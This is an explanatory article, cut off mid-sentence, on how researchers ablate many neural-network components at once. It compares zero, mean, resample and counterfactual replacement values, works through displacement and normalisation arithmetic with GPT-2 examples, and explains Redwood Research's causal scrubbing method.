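# Ablating many network components at once: off-distribution effects and how researchers correct for them

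## What an ablation measures and what the replacement value does

Ablation measures what one part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the part's output with a value that carries no information about that input, and records how much the network's answer changes. The technique is widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the procedure behind a trained network's answers from its internal computations. Choosing the replacement value is difficult even for a single part. It is harder when a researcher replaces the outputs of tens or thousands of parts in the same run, because the network may then enter internal states that never occurred in training. If its answers get worse, the cause may be the missing information or the disruptive effect of the replacement values on later computations.

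### A network as a running sum

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token's position the model holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Two kinds of part change these vectors. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP blocks, small networks made of neurons, transform the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already there. The name for the running total is the *residual stream*, and as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it, the stream at any depth is simply the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far:

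stream = embedding + output₁ + output₂ + … + outputₙ

After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine each token's probability of coming next.

The stream is a sum, so an ablation replaces one term with another, but it can also change how strongly later layers receive the other terms. The network normalises the stream before each layer reads it, subtracting the average of the vector's entries and dividing by the vector's length. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their analysis because, apart from a scaling factor, it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. That factor matters in an ablation, because if the substitute values halve the length of the stream, every later layer receives each unablated contribution at double its usual strength.

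### Two tests of a circuit

A *component* here is any part of a network that a researcher can ablate: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block, an edge (one part's output as received by one particular later part), or a piece of a weight matrix. A *joint ablation* replaces the outputs of a set of components, called the *ablated set*, in the same forward pass. The remaining components are the *retained components*.

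Most joint ablations test a *circuit*, a subset of components that supposedly carries out some task. Everything outside the circuit is its *complement*. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The right continuation is "John". A simple procedure for finding it is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They identified 26 heads that, they argued, implement this procedure.

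Researchers can test such a claim by ablating either the circuit or its complement, the rest of the network, as a table in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) sets out. Destroying performance by ablating the circuit would show that the circuit is necessary, and leaving performance intact after ablating the complement would show that it is sufficient.

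The sufficiency test is much the more violent of the two. Counting each head at each token position separately, the 26-head circuit amounts to 1.1 per cent of all such pairs, so testing it means replacing nearly 99 per cent of what the attention heads write. (Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks alone. When they did ablate every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.)

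Ablating components one at a time avoids the disruption of removing many at once, but it misses redundancy. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the simplified example of a component C that fires if either A or B does. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so a researcher who tested each separately would conclude that both are irrelevant. Real networks have this kind of redundancy. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three together, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads made up most of the loss. To find out what the model does without any heads doing this job, researchers have to ablate the backups too.

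### Measuring the change

Papers on ablation commonly use three measures of output. The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "John" minus "Mary". Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts of this type, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. *Cross-entropy* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. A probability of 49 per cent gives a loss of about 0.71, and certainty gives zero. *KL divergence* compares two probability distributions. If P is the full model's predictions and Q is the ablated model's, it is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q), which is zero only when the two are identical.

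Logit difference and KL divergence can give conflicting results for the same experiment. Logit difference ignores anything that raises or lowers the logits of both names equally, which is convenient if only the choice between them matters. But an ablated model can then score as well as the original model even if it now ranks a quite different word first. KL divergence detects that failure but, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, also picks up a good deal of variation unrelated to the task.

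Two summary figures build on these. A *faithfulness score* measures how closely the model with the complement ablated matches the full model, often by expressing the ablated model's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. The *ablation loss gap*, a term from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), is the ablated model's loss minus the full model's. Both losses are measured against the full model's predictions rather than the correct answers. If the loss is KL divergence, the full model's loss is zero, so the gap equals the divergence between the two models' predictions.

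### Four replacement values

Researchers must choose what replaces the ablated output. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn that this choice may change which circuit a search procedure recovers for the same model and task. Four choices are standard. In the examples below, the ablated component is a name-mover head at the last word of the Mary-and-John prompt, where it normally writes a vector that raises the logit of "John".

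*Zero ablation* sets the output to zero, so the head adds nothing to the stream. The usual objection is that zero has no special meaning to the network. A component whose output is always near some large value supplies a constant that later components may depend on, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this was why zeros gave them noisy results. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) add in *Circuit Breaking* that a zero in an unusual place can act as a strong signal to the components downstream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that only networks whose training randomly dropped whole layers will have processed such zeros regularly. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), circuits had to retain more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to keep performing well. Researchers still use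 zero ablation because it is easy to do. The main experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) use it, with a repeat under mean ablation as a check.

*Mean ablation* sets the output to the component's average over a stated set of inputs. Averaged over many prompts with different names, the head's output favours names in general but no particular name. However, the mean need not be a plausible output for the component, as the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a two-dimensional picture of activations. Suppose a component writes two numbers that encode the day of the week as an angle, so that its output always lies on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The average over the seven days is (0, 0), but the component never produces that value or anything near it, so training has not constrained what later components do with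 it. In this example the mean is zero, so replacing the output with the mean is no better than replacing it with zero.

*Resample ablation* sets the output to the value the component takes on another input, the *donor input*, which the researcher draws at random. If the donor is "After lunch, Alice and Tom went to the park. Alice gave the ball to", the head now writes a vector that raises "Tom". The component really produces any such value, so the value lies on the circle rather than at its centre. But the replacement also carries information from the donor, so it removes the head's evidence for "John" and adds evidence for "Tom". Researchers usually average the effects of replacements from many donors. McGrath and colleagues point out that this is quite different from mean ablation, which measures the effect of one average replacement. In a nonlinear network, the two results may not be close.

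*Counterfactual ablation* is resampling with a donor that matches the original except in the detail the task depends on. With "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to" as the donor, the head writes a vector that makes "Mary" more likely, while the store, the apple and the grammar stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda list corrupted prompts that show how different donors isolate different details. The list below adapts their prompts to the sentence used here.

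| Donor input | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the apple to | The recipient's name, but not its place in the sentence |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to | The recipient's name and its place |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave the apple to | No name occurs twice, so nothing singles out a recipient |
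| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave the apple to | All the names, and again none occurs twice |

Researchers have to construct matched donors separately for each task, and for many ordinary behaviours there is no obvious way to do so. Li and Janson also point out that a matched donor depends on the original input, so its activations can still contain useful information about that input. When they do, the ablation is only partial.

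### What stays constant

Researchers also often choose mean ablation because it removes what varies across the reference inputs and keeps what they share. In every Mary-and-John prompt, for example, the next word should be a name. A researcher who only wants to know how the model picks *which* name can replace the outputs of the components that make the model predict a name at all with their means, and this preserves their contribution. Zero ablation would remove that contribution, so the circuit would have to include those components too.

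Researchers therefore have to choose the reference set carefully. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every original prompt repeats a name and a mean over those prompts would have preserved part of the information they meant to remove. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

Miller and colleagues show the consequence in a toy transformer that implements a known program, which outputs the proportion of x's among the characters so far. The program uses only the token positions from one of the edges, and these are the same for every input. Under resample ablation the edge is dispensable, because the donor input supplies the same positions. Zero ablation removes the positions, which makes the edge essential. Both results are correct, but the two ablations test different things,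 so a reader can't tell what was tested if a circuit is reported without its replacement value.

### How much signal a replacement removes

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the choices on one scale. They work with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the asserted fact. Let a be a neuron's activation on the statement under test, a′ its activation on the partner statement, m the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. A replacement value v then has the dose

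λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the model is unchanged, and λ = −1 corresponds to a swap with the partner. The neuron loses its signal about truth only at λ = 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that m = 4. On the true statement Δ is −4, and replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal at twice its natural strength. On the false statement Δ is +4, and zero gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal. Zero is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. The mean does better but can still miss the midpoint. In a dataset where three quarters of the statements are true, the mean is 5, which leaves half the signal on a true statement.

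In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested responded in proportion to the dose for doses between −1 and 1. Below −1, the response levelled off. The same rule held for seven of the ten attention heads that their intervention could reach in the Mary-and-John circuit of GPT-2 small. In the four larger models, though, they set the dose of only one or two neurons at a time. A joint ablation gives each component its own dose, which the experimenter normally doesn't know.

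### Lost information and added damage

The *displacement* of an activation is the difference between its value after the intervention and its value without it. Activations are *off-distribution* if they are unlike those the network produces on ordinary inputs. A larger displacement does not always move an activation further off-distribution. On the circle, replacing a point with the one opposite displaces the activation by 2 and gives an ordinary value, while replacing it with the centre displaces it by only 1 and gives a value that no activation ever takes.

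Replacement values that are each ordinary by themselves can still be off-distribution in combination. Suppose two components both encode the day of the week and a researcher resamples one of them. Each output is still on its circle, but the first now represents Tuesday and the second Saturday, a combination that never occurred in training. Replacing more components creates more opportunities for such conflicts and also makes the displacements larger (the next section gives the arithmetic).

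Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. *Deletion* removes information that the original output carried about the input, and only this effect is relevant to what the component was for. *Spoofing* inserts information that is false or that contradicts the retained components, so the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed any input during training.

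Their framework also helps separate lost information from spoofing, the damage done by the replacement value. Zeros, means and values resampled from independently drawn donors are all independent of the input, so each removes all the information the component carried about it. If the three give different losses for the same component, the differences must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation follows this reasoning and fits the constant that gives the lowest loss. It does not measure how much of that loss still comes from spoofing, which is the important question when a large set of components is ablated.

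## How displacement grows with the number of ablated components: a worked example

Replacing one component's output may barely change the residual stream, but a hundred replacements can add up to a large change, depending on the replacement value and how the outputs vary together. We can work out much of this with elementary algebra. Examples A and B use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

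### Four formulas

Let S be the sum of the ablated components' outputs at one position in the stream. S varies from input to input. Call its mean M and its total variance V, the average squared distance between S and M. An ablation puts another sum, R, in the place of S, so the displacement is R − S. For any R that is independent of the current input, as zeros, means and random donors' outputs are,

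expected squared displacement = V + average squared distance between R and M

To see why, write R − S as (R − M) − (S − M) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because R is independent of S and S − M has an average of zero. The first term, V, is the same for every uninformative replacement. Only the second depends on the researcher's choice:

| Replacement | Expected squared displacement | Mean of the new sum | Variance of the new sum |
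|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | V | M | 0 |
| Zero | V + \|M\|² | 0 | 0 |
| One donor for the whole set | 2V | M | V |
| A different donor for each component | V + W | M | W |

W is the sum of the components' separate variances. With one donor, R is the value of S on another input, so it varies as much as S does. With separate donors, the outputs come from unrelated inputs, so their variances add up to W.

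The mean gives the smallest displacement in the table. Li and Janson point out that it would also give the smallest squared error in the model's output if all later computation were linear.

The formula doesn't cover a counterfactual donor, because the donor depends on the input. If r is the correlation between S on the original and S on its matched donor, the expected squared displacement is 2V(1 − r). When r is above 0.5, the matched donor moves the sum less than the mean does, and at r = 0.9 the expected squared displacement is only 0.2V. Heimersheim and Nanda report that patching from a related prompt tends to keep a model closer to its usual activations than zero or mean ablation does, and this correlation is one reason to expect that result.

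### Example A: independent components with similar means

Suppose k independent components write along one direction, each with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Then M is 0.5k, V is k, and the natural standard deviation of S is √k. Because the components are independent, W equals V and sharing a donor makes no difference.

| k | Natural S (mean ± s.d.) | Squared displacement: mean | Zero | Donor | Shift of the sum under zeros, in natural s.d. |
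|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 ± 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 ± 3.2 | 10 | 35 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50 ± 10 | 100 | 2,600 | 200 | 5 |

Zero ablation causes less displacement than resampling when one component is ablated, the same amount at four, and increasingly more beyond that. This is because the means add up in proportion to k, while the random variation partly cancels and grows only with √k. If S is normally distributed, it is zero or below on about three inputs in ten for a single component, but on fewer than one in a million for a hundred components.

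This result assumes that the means all point the same way and that the components are independent. If the means were perpendicular to one another, |M|² would be 0.25k, a quarter of V for a set of any size. If every two components had a correlation of 0.1, V for a hundred of them would be 1,090 instead of 100. The natural standard deviation would then be 33, so setting the components to zero would shift the sum by only 1.5 standard deviations. Separate donors would produce sums that vary too little, with a standard deviation of 10.

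The size of the means depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared replacement with zeros and with means on the one per cent of units most involved in each of a range of grammatical phenomena. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the mean activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, and the performance drops under zeros and under means correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose means often differ significantly from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The |M|² term therefore probably matters more for the much-studied GPT-2 circuits than for many newer models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) also found most attention neurons centred near zero, which they say is why zeros and means did similar damage in the loss curves covered in a later section.

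When only a few components are ablated, the choice between zero and mean ablation may hardly matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with means, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by only about 6 per cent, so most of the drop came from losing those particular heads.

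### Example B: components that cancel

Now take fifty independent pairs of components that all write along the same direction. Each output has mean 0 and variance 1, and within a pair the second output is always the negative of the first. The hundred outputs sum to zero on every input, so V and M are both zero, while W is 100.

Zero ablation and mean ablation leave this sum unchanged. So does resampling every component from the same donor input, because the pairs cancel on that input too. Resampling each component from a different donor input breaks the cancellation, and the sum, which never varied in training, now has a standard deviation of √100 = 10.

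Mean-ablating only one member of each pair also displaces the total, because nothing cancels the other member's output. As a researcher mean-ablates the first members of the fifty pairs one by one, the standard deviation of the total rises from 0 to √50, about 7. It falls back to 0 as the researcher ablates the second members. Displacement therefore does not always grow with the number of ablated components.

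In this example, a researcher who ran only the joint ablation would miss a hundred active components, because removing all of them leaves the total unchanged even though removing any one changes it. Partial cancellation also occurs in real models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes "erasure" neurons that subtract part of what an earlier component has added to a logit. In the paper's illustration, the earlier component adds x and the later one subtracts 0.7x. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that, because of cancellation, a circuit that includes half of the helpful components and none of the opposing ones can match the full model's score.

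### Far from the original, or far from anything natural

As the circle example showed, a large displacement can still end at an ordinary value. The last two columns of the first table compare each new sum with the natural values of S. A single donor moves S further than the mean does, by 2V instead of V, but only the single donor reproduces both the natural mean and variance.

Mean ablation preserves the mean of S but removes its variation. The mean is usually a typical value along a single direction, but often not in many dimensions, as the circle example shows. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 entries. If each entry of S varied independently with variance 1, S would nearly always lie between 26 and 30 units from its mean.

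Miller and colleagues recommend mean and resample ablation because both keep a model closer to its usual activations than zero ablation does. When ablating several components at once, researchers also need to specify whether the components take their replacement activations from the same donor input. The same choice comes up in causal scrubbing, which the next section covers.

Ablation can inflate the loss even when S is perfectly natural. Li and Janson describe a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information disappears, the classifier can at best give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one and the loss is infinite, even though the network really produces every activation involved.

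The new S may also be inconsistent with the retained components. In example B, suppose we ablate one member of each pair and take all fifty replacement values from one donor. These values are consistent with each other, so their sum is natural by itself, but they no longer cancel the retained members of the pairs. The total then has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 7 if we had used means.

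Some conflict is almost unavoidable because, as Li and Janson note, a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Nearly any replacement therefore creates a combination that no input would produce. By their account, this matters only if later computation treats the combination differently. S can't show whether it does, because its calculation leaves out the rest of the network.

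### Normalisation

A displaced stream first passes through the normalisation step. If an ablation changes the stream's length from L to L′, every retained contribution comes out of that step L/L′ times as large as it would without the ablation.

If the ablation removes a share f of the stream's squared length, the multiplier is 1/√(1 − f). Removing 2 per cent of the squared length strengthens the retained contributions by 1 per cent, and removing half strengthens them by 41 per cent. Removing three quarters halves the stream's length, which doubles the retained contributions, and removing 96 per cent makes them five times as strong. The effect of ablating one small component is therefore a poor guide to the effect of ablating a large set.

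This amplification can conceal lost information. Say that the full model's logit difference is 3.5, of which the retained components supply 2 and the ablated ones 1.5. If the ablation halves the stream, the retained 2 becomes 4. The ablated model now favours the right answer more strongly than the full model did, although it has lost 43 per cent of the evidence. (A later section covers pruned circuits that exploit this.)

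For a single head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda derive the same effect as a formula. In the notation used here, it is

change in logit = (L/L′ − 1) × original logit + (L/L′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a correct token has a logit of 15, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablation removes that contribution and L/L′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the head's contribution. If L/L′ is 1.05, the change is 0.75 − 0.525, or about +0.23, so removing a helpful head raises the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small model in which only normalisation could have caused the increases. For another head in the same model, they examined the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most. The stream became shorter on 91 per cent of those tokens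 under resampling, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

Resampling also shortens the stream, even though the donor's output is about as long as the output it replaces, because a head's output often points the same way as the rest of the stream and a random donor's output doesn't. For example, two vectors of length 1 that point the same way have a sum of length 2. Replacing one with a perpendicular vector of length 1 reduces the sum's length to 1.41, and replacing it with zero reduces it to 1.

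A large enough displacement has the opposite effect. Ahmad and colleagues expand the squared length of the stream h after a displacement D as

|h + D|² = |h|² + 2 h·D + |D|²

When D opposes the stream, the middle term is negative, so the stream shrinks at first, but the last term grows with the square of the displacement and eventually outweighs it. In three of the four larger models, swapping the one or two neurons most responsible for a true-or-false verdict to their opposite values kept the final multiplier between 0.99 and 1.08. Displacements four times as large widened the range to between 0.89 and 1.16.

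Ahmad and colleagues conclude that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they audited, whereas Rushing and Nanda put its share at around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. The results are compatible because a swap replaces a contribution with one of similar size, while a deletion only removes it. Ahmad and colleagues also say that deletion experiments need a control for normalisation. Neither set of measurements shows how the length changes as more components are ablated, because one covers single heads and the other covers one or two neurons.

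Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation, which means dividing by the length from the unablated run. Freezing keeps the retained contributions at their usual strength. But if the stream has shrunk by half, the next layer receives a vector half the usual length, which also never occurred in training.

### Attention and MLP blocks

An attention head computes a score for each earlier position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one and set how much the head reads from each position. Each score is the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current position and one from the earlier position. If normalisation doubles the retained contributions at both positions, it quadruples the part of the score that comes from them. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 73 and 27 per cent, while scores of 4 and 0 give 98 and 2 per cent,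 so a head that used to blend two positions now reads almost entirely from one.

Researchers can measure the effect of this route by recording the attention weights in an unablated run and reusing them in the ablated one. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) did this and found results similar to ordinary zero ablation, so changed attention weights accounted for little of the damage in that case.

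MLP neurons cause a different problem because they respond to thresholds. Suppose a neuron takes the sum S of the hundred components in example A, which is 50 ± 10, and outputs the amount by which S exceeds 40, or zero if S is below 40. Its average output is 10.8. Zeroing any one component lowers that average by 0.43, so the hundred single effects add up to 43, but zeroing all the components at once lowers it by only 10.8, to zero. A second neuron outputs the amount by which S falls below 40, or zero if S is above 40. Its average output is 0.8. The hundred single effects add up to a rise of only 7, but zeroing all the components at once raises the average by 39. Although the components and the displacement of S are the same in both cases, single ablations overstate the joint effect fourfold for the first neuron and understate it more than fivefold for the second.

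### When the sum is no longer a guide

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) ablated increasing numbers of feature maps in small image-recognition networks and found zeros significantly *less* damaging than means, contrary to the table of formulas, which ranks the mean ahead of zero in every case. This is probably because units in such networks often output exactly zero when their feature is absent. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes, while zero is its correct output on 90% of inputs. The mean still has the smaller expected squared displacement, 9 compared with 10 for zero. Setting a hundred such units to their means preserves their average total, but the next layer then receives input as if all hundred features were faintly present.

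Replacing even one component's output with its mean can move it outside the range in which later parts of the network respond proportionally. Ahmad and colleagues checked this for two name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. For each pair of matched prompts, they took the natural range to be the interval between the head's values on the two prompts. The mean fell outside that interval in 8 per cent of pairs for one head and 40 per cent for the other.

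The formulas also treat the retained components as fixed, but they react to ablation, as GPT-2 small's backup heads do when the name movers are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the eight backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from each single ablation. They write a joint effect as the sum of the single effects plus a correction for every pair of components, every triple, and so on. A hundred components form 4,950 pairs, so the corrections can be large in total even if each one is tiny.

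Their experiments also separate the size of a disturbance from its content. After removing the name movers, they ranked the other heads by how much more each one mattered. The backup ranked higher in 94 per cent of comparisons between a known backup and another head. The figure rose to 98 per cent with the normalisation frozen, so rescaling had not produced the result. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and displacement of the model's output. When they removed those sets instead, the backup ranked higher in 40 per cent of comparisons, slightly worse than chance.

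## The case for resampling: causal scrubbing

In December 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for resampling over zero and mean ablation and used it to build *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of how a network does something. The method resamples every activation that could change without hurting the network's performance if the explanation were right. A single run can mix activations from dozens of inputs, so whether they fit together matters far more than when a researcher resamples one head.

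### From an explanation to a set of swaps

A hypothesis in *Causal scrubbing* has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph meant to explain it, and a map from the nodes of the simpler graph to nodes of the network. In the post's running example, a network reads three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that node A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, node B computes whether the second does, node D computes whether at least one of them does, and node C and the third number are irrelevant.

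If this is right, the activation of A on the input (5, 6, 7) can come from the input (8, 0, 4) instead, because the first number exceeds 3 in both. The activation of C can come from any input. The algorithm makes all such swaps together. It works backwards from the output, and for each node in the explanation it draws a random input on which that node should have the same value. It then does the same for the nodes that feed into that node. For parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, it draws an input with no restriction.

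The score compares the loss after scrubbing with the original loss and with a "shuffled" loss, which pairs the model's outputs with the wrong inputs' labels at random:

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled loss) / (original loss − shuffled loss) × 100%

The Redwood team tried this on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They made three claims, about which three heads matter, what feeds two of those heads, and what feeds the third. The first and second claims together scored 88 per cent, and the first and third scored 84 per cent. All three together scored 72 per cent, in runs that combined up to 51 different inputs.

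These percentages are easy to overinterpret. The original loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss was 4.30, because confident wrong answers raise the loss sharply. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.57, or 87 per cent on the scale above. The full hypothesis, at 72 per cent, had a loss of 1.22, so the scrubbed network did worse than a constant guess. The team chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, which a constant guess does not explain.

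Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of *Causal scrubbing*, wrote in a later comment on it that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the numbers. He still defended making every swap at once because he saw no other way to get a single score for a whole explanation.

### The objections to zeros and means

When researchers say a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that later components don't use any information its output carries about the current input. Later components may still depend on the output having its usual range and spread. A stricter definition, that the network never uses the output at all, would call for replacing it with enormous numbers, and almost any network would fail that test. Resampling tests exactly the weaker claim. It replaces the output with its value on another, randomly chosen input, which keeps the usual distribution and breaks only the link to the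 current input. Replacing the output with zero or its mean tests whether a slightly different network, one without the component, would still work.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* adds three more specific objections, one of which is that zeros and means take activations outside their natural range in an unprincipled way, as in the circle example earlier. This is a good argument for resampling a single component, because the component does produce every resampled value on some input. For hundreds of components, it holds only if the values could also occur together on one input. Using one shared donor makes the ablated components consistent with each other, though not with the retained ones. Using separate donors doesn't ensure either kind of consistency. In the earlier example of cancelling pairs, separate donors were the only replacement for the full set that changed the sum.

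Another objection is that mean ablation can make performance either better or worse. The appendix describes a hypothetical model that predicts a number, and its predictions are larger when one module is set to its mean, a value the module never takes in normal use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean adds 2 to the prediction and that the module is irrelevant to the data at hand. If the model's predictions are 3 too high on these data, mean ablation raises the error to 5 and the module looks useful. If they are 3 too low, the error falls to 1 and the module looks harmful. Resampling leaves the error at 3 in both cases, because every natural value of an irrelevant module gives the same prediction.

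Resampling gives less protection against off-distribution effects as more modules are ablated. Setting one module to any of its natural values may be harmless while the others behave normally, but training doesn't constrain how the network responds to combinations of values that never occur together. The network can respond to such a combination as arbitrarily as it does to an unnatural value in a single module.

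The last objection is that zero and mean ablation remove variation that the model relies on. The appendix gives the example of a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but if dropout removes M2, a third module, M3, takes over. Suppose M2's mean output is zero. Zero and mean ablation then affect the rest of the network just as dropout does, so M3 activates and M2 appears useless. Resampling M2 keeps its output nonzero, so M3 stays off and performance drops.

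The Redwood team call this example somewhat unrealistic, though GPT-2 small's backup heads also compensate when the name movers are removed. The objection matters less for a joint ablation that includes the backup, because zeroing M2 and M3 together also reveals the loss. The drop under resampling isn't a clean measure of M2's contribution either, because M2 now supplies information about the wrong input, and part of the drop comes from this spoofing. The formulas in the previous section imply that, with many components, only a shared donor is sure to preserve the variation of their sum.

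### One donor, one per group, or one each

The appendix discusses how to choose donors. Suppose four activations are irrelevant under a hypothesis: R and S, which feed into an important node V, and X and Y, which feed into an important node Z. A researcher could take all four from one donor, use one donor for R and S and another for X and Y, or use a separate donor for each. The Redwood team consider all three options reasonable, but as tests of slightly different hypotheses. Taking activations from separate donors adds the claim that the correlations between them don't matter either, so using more donors tests a stronger claim.

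By default, they use one donor for all the irrelevant inputs to the same important node, and different donors for different important nodes. They give two reasons for not using a separate donor for every irrelevant input. First, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. An attention layer drawn as one node would get one donor, but the same layer drawn as eight heads would get eight, although the network is identical. Second, they don't want to test such an extreme claim. They want the inputs to each node to stay "somewhat reasonable", with some of their usual correlations, though they aren't sure which correlations matter. With separate donors, a researcher would immediately have to add claims about which nodes belong together, just to keep the loss from becoming very high.

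The default only partly solves the problem of how to draw the graph. A researcher may also rewrite an important node as two nodes, each with its own donor.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a single donor for each test example. It studies a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, so after "Mr. Dursley" and then "Mrs. Durs", it predicts "ley". The head reads the residual stream to compute *queries* and *keys*, which determine where it attends, and *values*, which determine what it copies.

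The initial hypothesis was that queries and values come only from the token embeddings, and keys only from a head that attends to the previous token. The team scrubbed each of these three inputs alone, then all three together, and repeated this as they refined the hypothesis. Resampling the induction heads' whole output raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each score is the percentage of that increase that the scrub avoided. The last two columns below compare the sum of the separate shortfalls from 100 per cent with the shortfall from scrubbing all three inputs together.

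| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Sum of separate shortfalls | Joint shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 | 80 | 65 |
| Adds the first layer's average attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 | 41 | 38 |
| Adds the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 | 25 | 24 |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 | 8 | 9 |
| Approximates three of those heads instead | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 | 15 | 14 |

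If conflicts between the replacements had compounded, the joint shortfall should have been well above the sum of the separate shortfalls. It was below that sum or within a point of it every time. So for a two-layer model and a shared donor, joint scrubbing did about as much damage as expected from the separate scrubs. The separate scrubs may themselves contain some spoofing.

Separate donors can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. In its appendix, *Causal scrubbing* considers a neuron that represents two variables at once. Interference between them adds a random error to the output. Suppose a researcher writes this error as two equal halves and gives each half its own donor. If the original error has a variance of 1, each half has a variance of 1/4, and their sum has a variance of 1/2 because the donors are independent. The scrubbed network therefore makes smaller errors than the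 real one, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis omits a useful component.

The same thing happened with the parenthesis classifier. One of its heads detects points in the string where the nesting goes wrong. When the team took the head's whole input at each position from one donor, the hypothesis recovered 77 per cent of the loss. They then split that input into four terms with separate donors, and the score rose to 84 per cent, even though the split made the hypothesis more specific and should not have improved the score. The input carried some evidence of imbalance that the hypothesis left out, and mixing terms from different donors partly removed it. The team concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate.

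As a remedy, they proposed letting a critic tighten the hypothesis, for example by requiring certain terms to share a donor, and checking whether the score changes. In this case the critic would bring the score back to 77 per cent. They had no general method for finding such changes to the hypothesis, and had not solved the case where the critic wants to redraw the graph in a way that doesn't fit the original.

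### As random as the explanation allows

Causal scrubbing can be described as giving every path through the graph its own copy of the input. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues prove in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that the method draws these copies from the maximum-entropy (most random) distribution that satisfies one constraint: the values arriving together at each node of the explanation must have the same joint distribution as if a single input supplied the whole graph.

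The proof works back from the output one node at a time. Let y be a node's output, x the inputs to that node, and z the values on the other branches. Then

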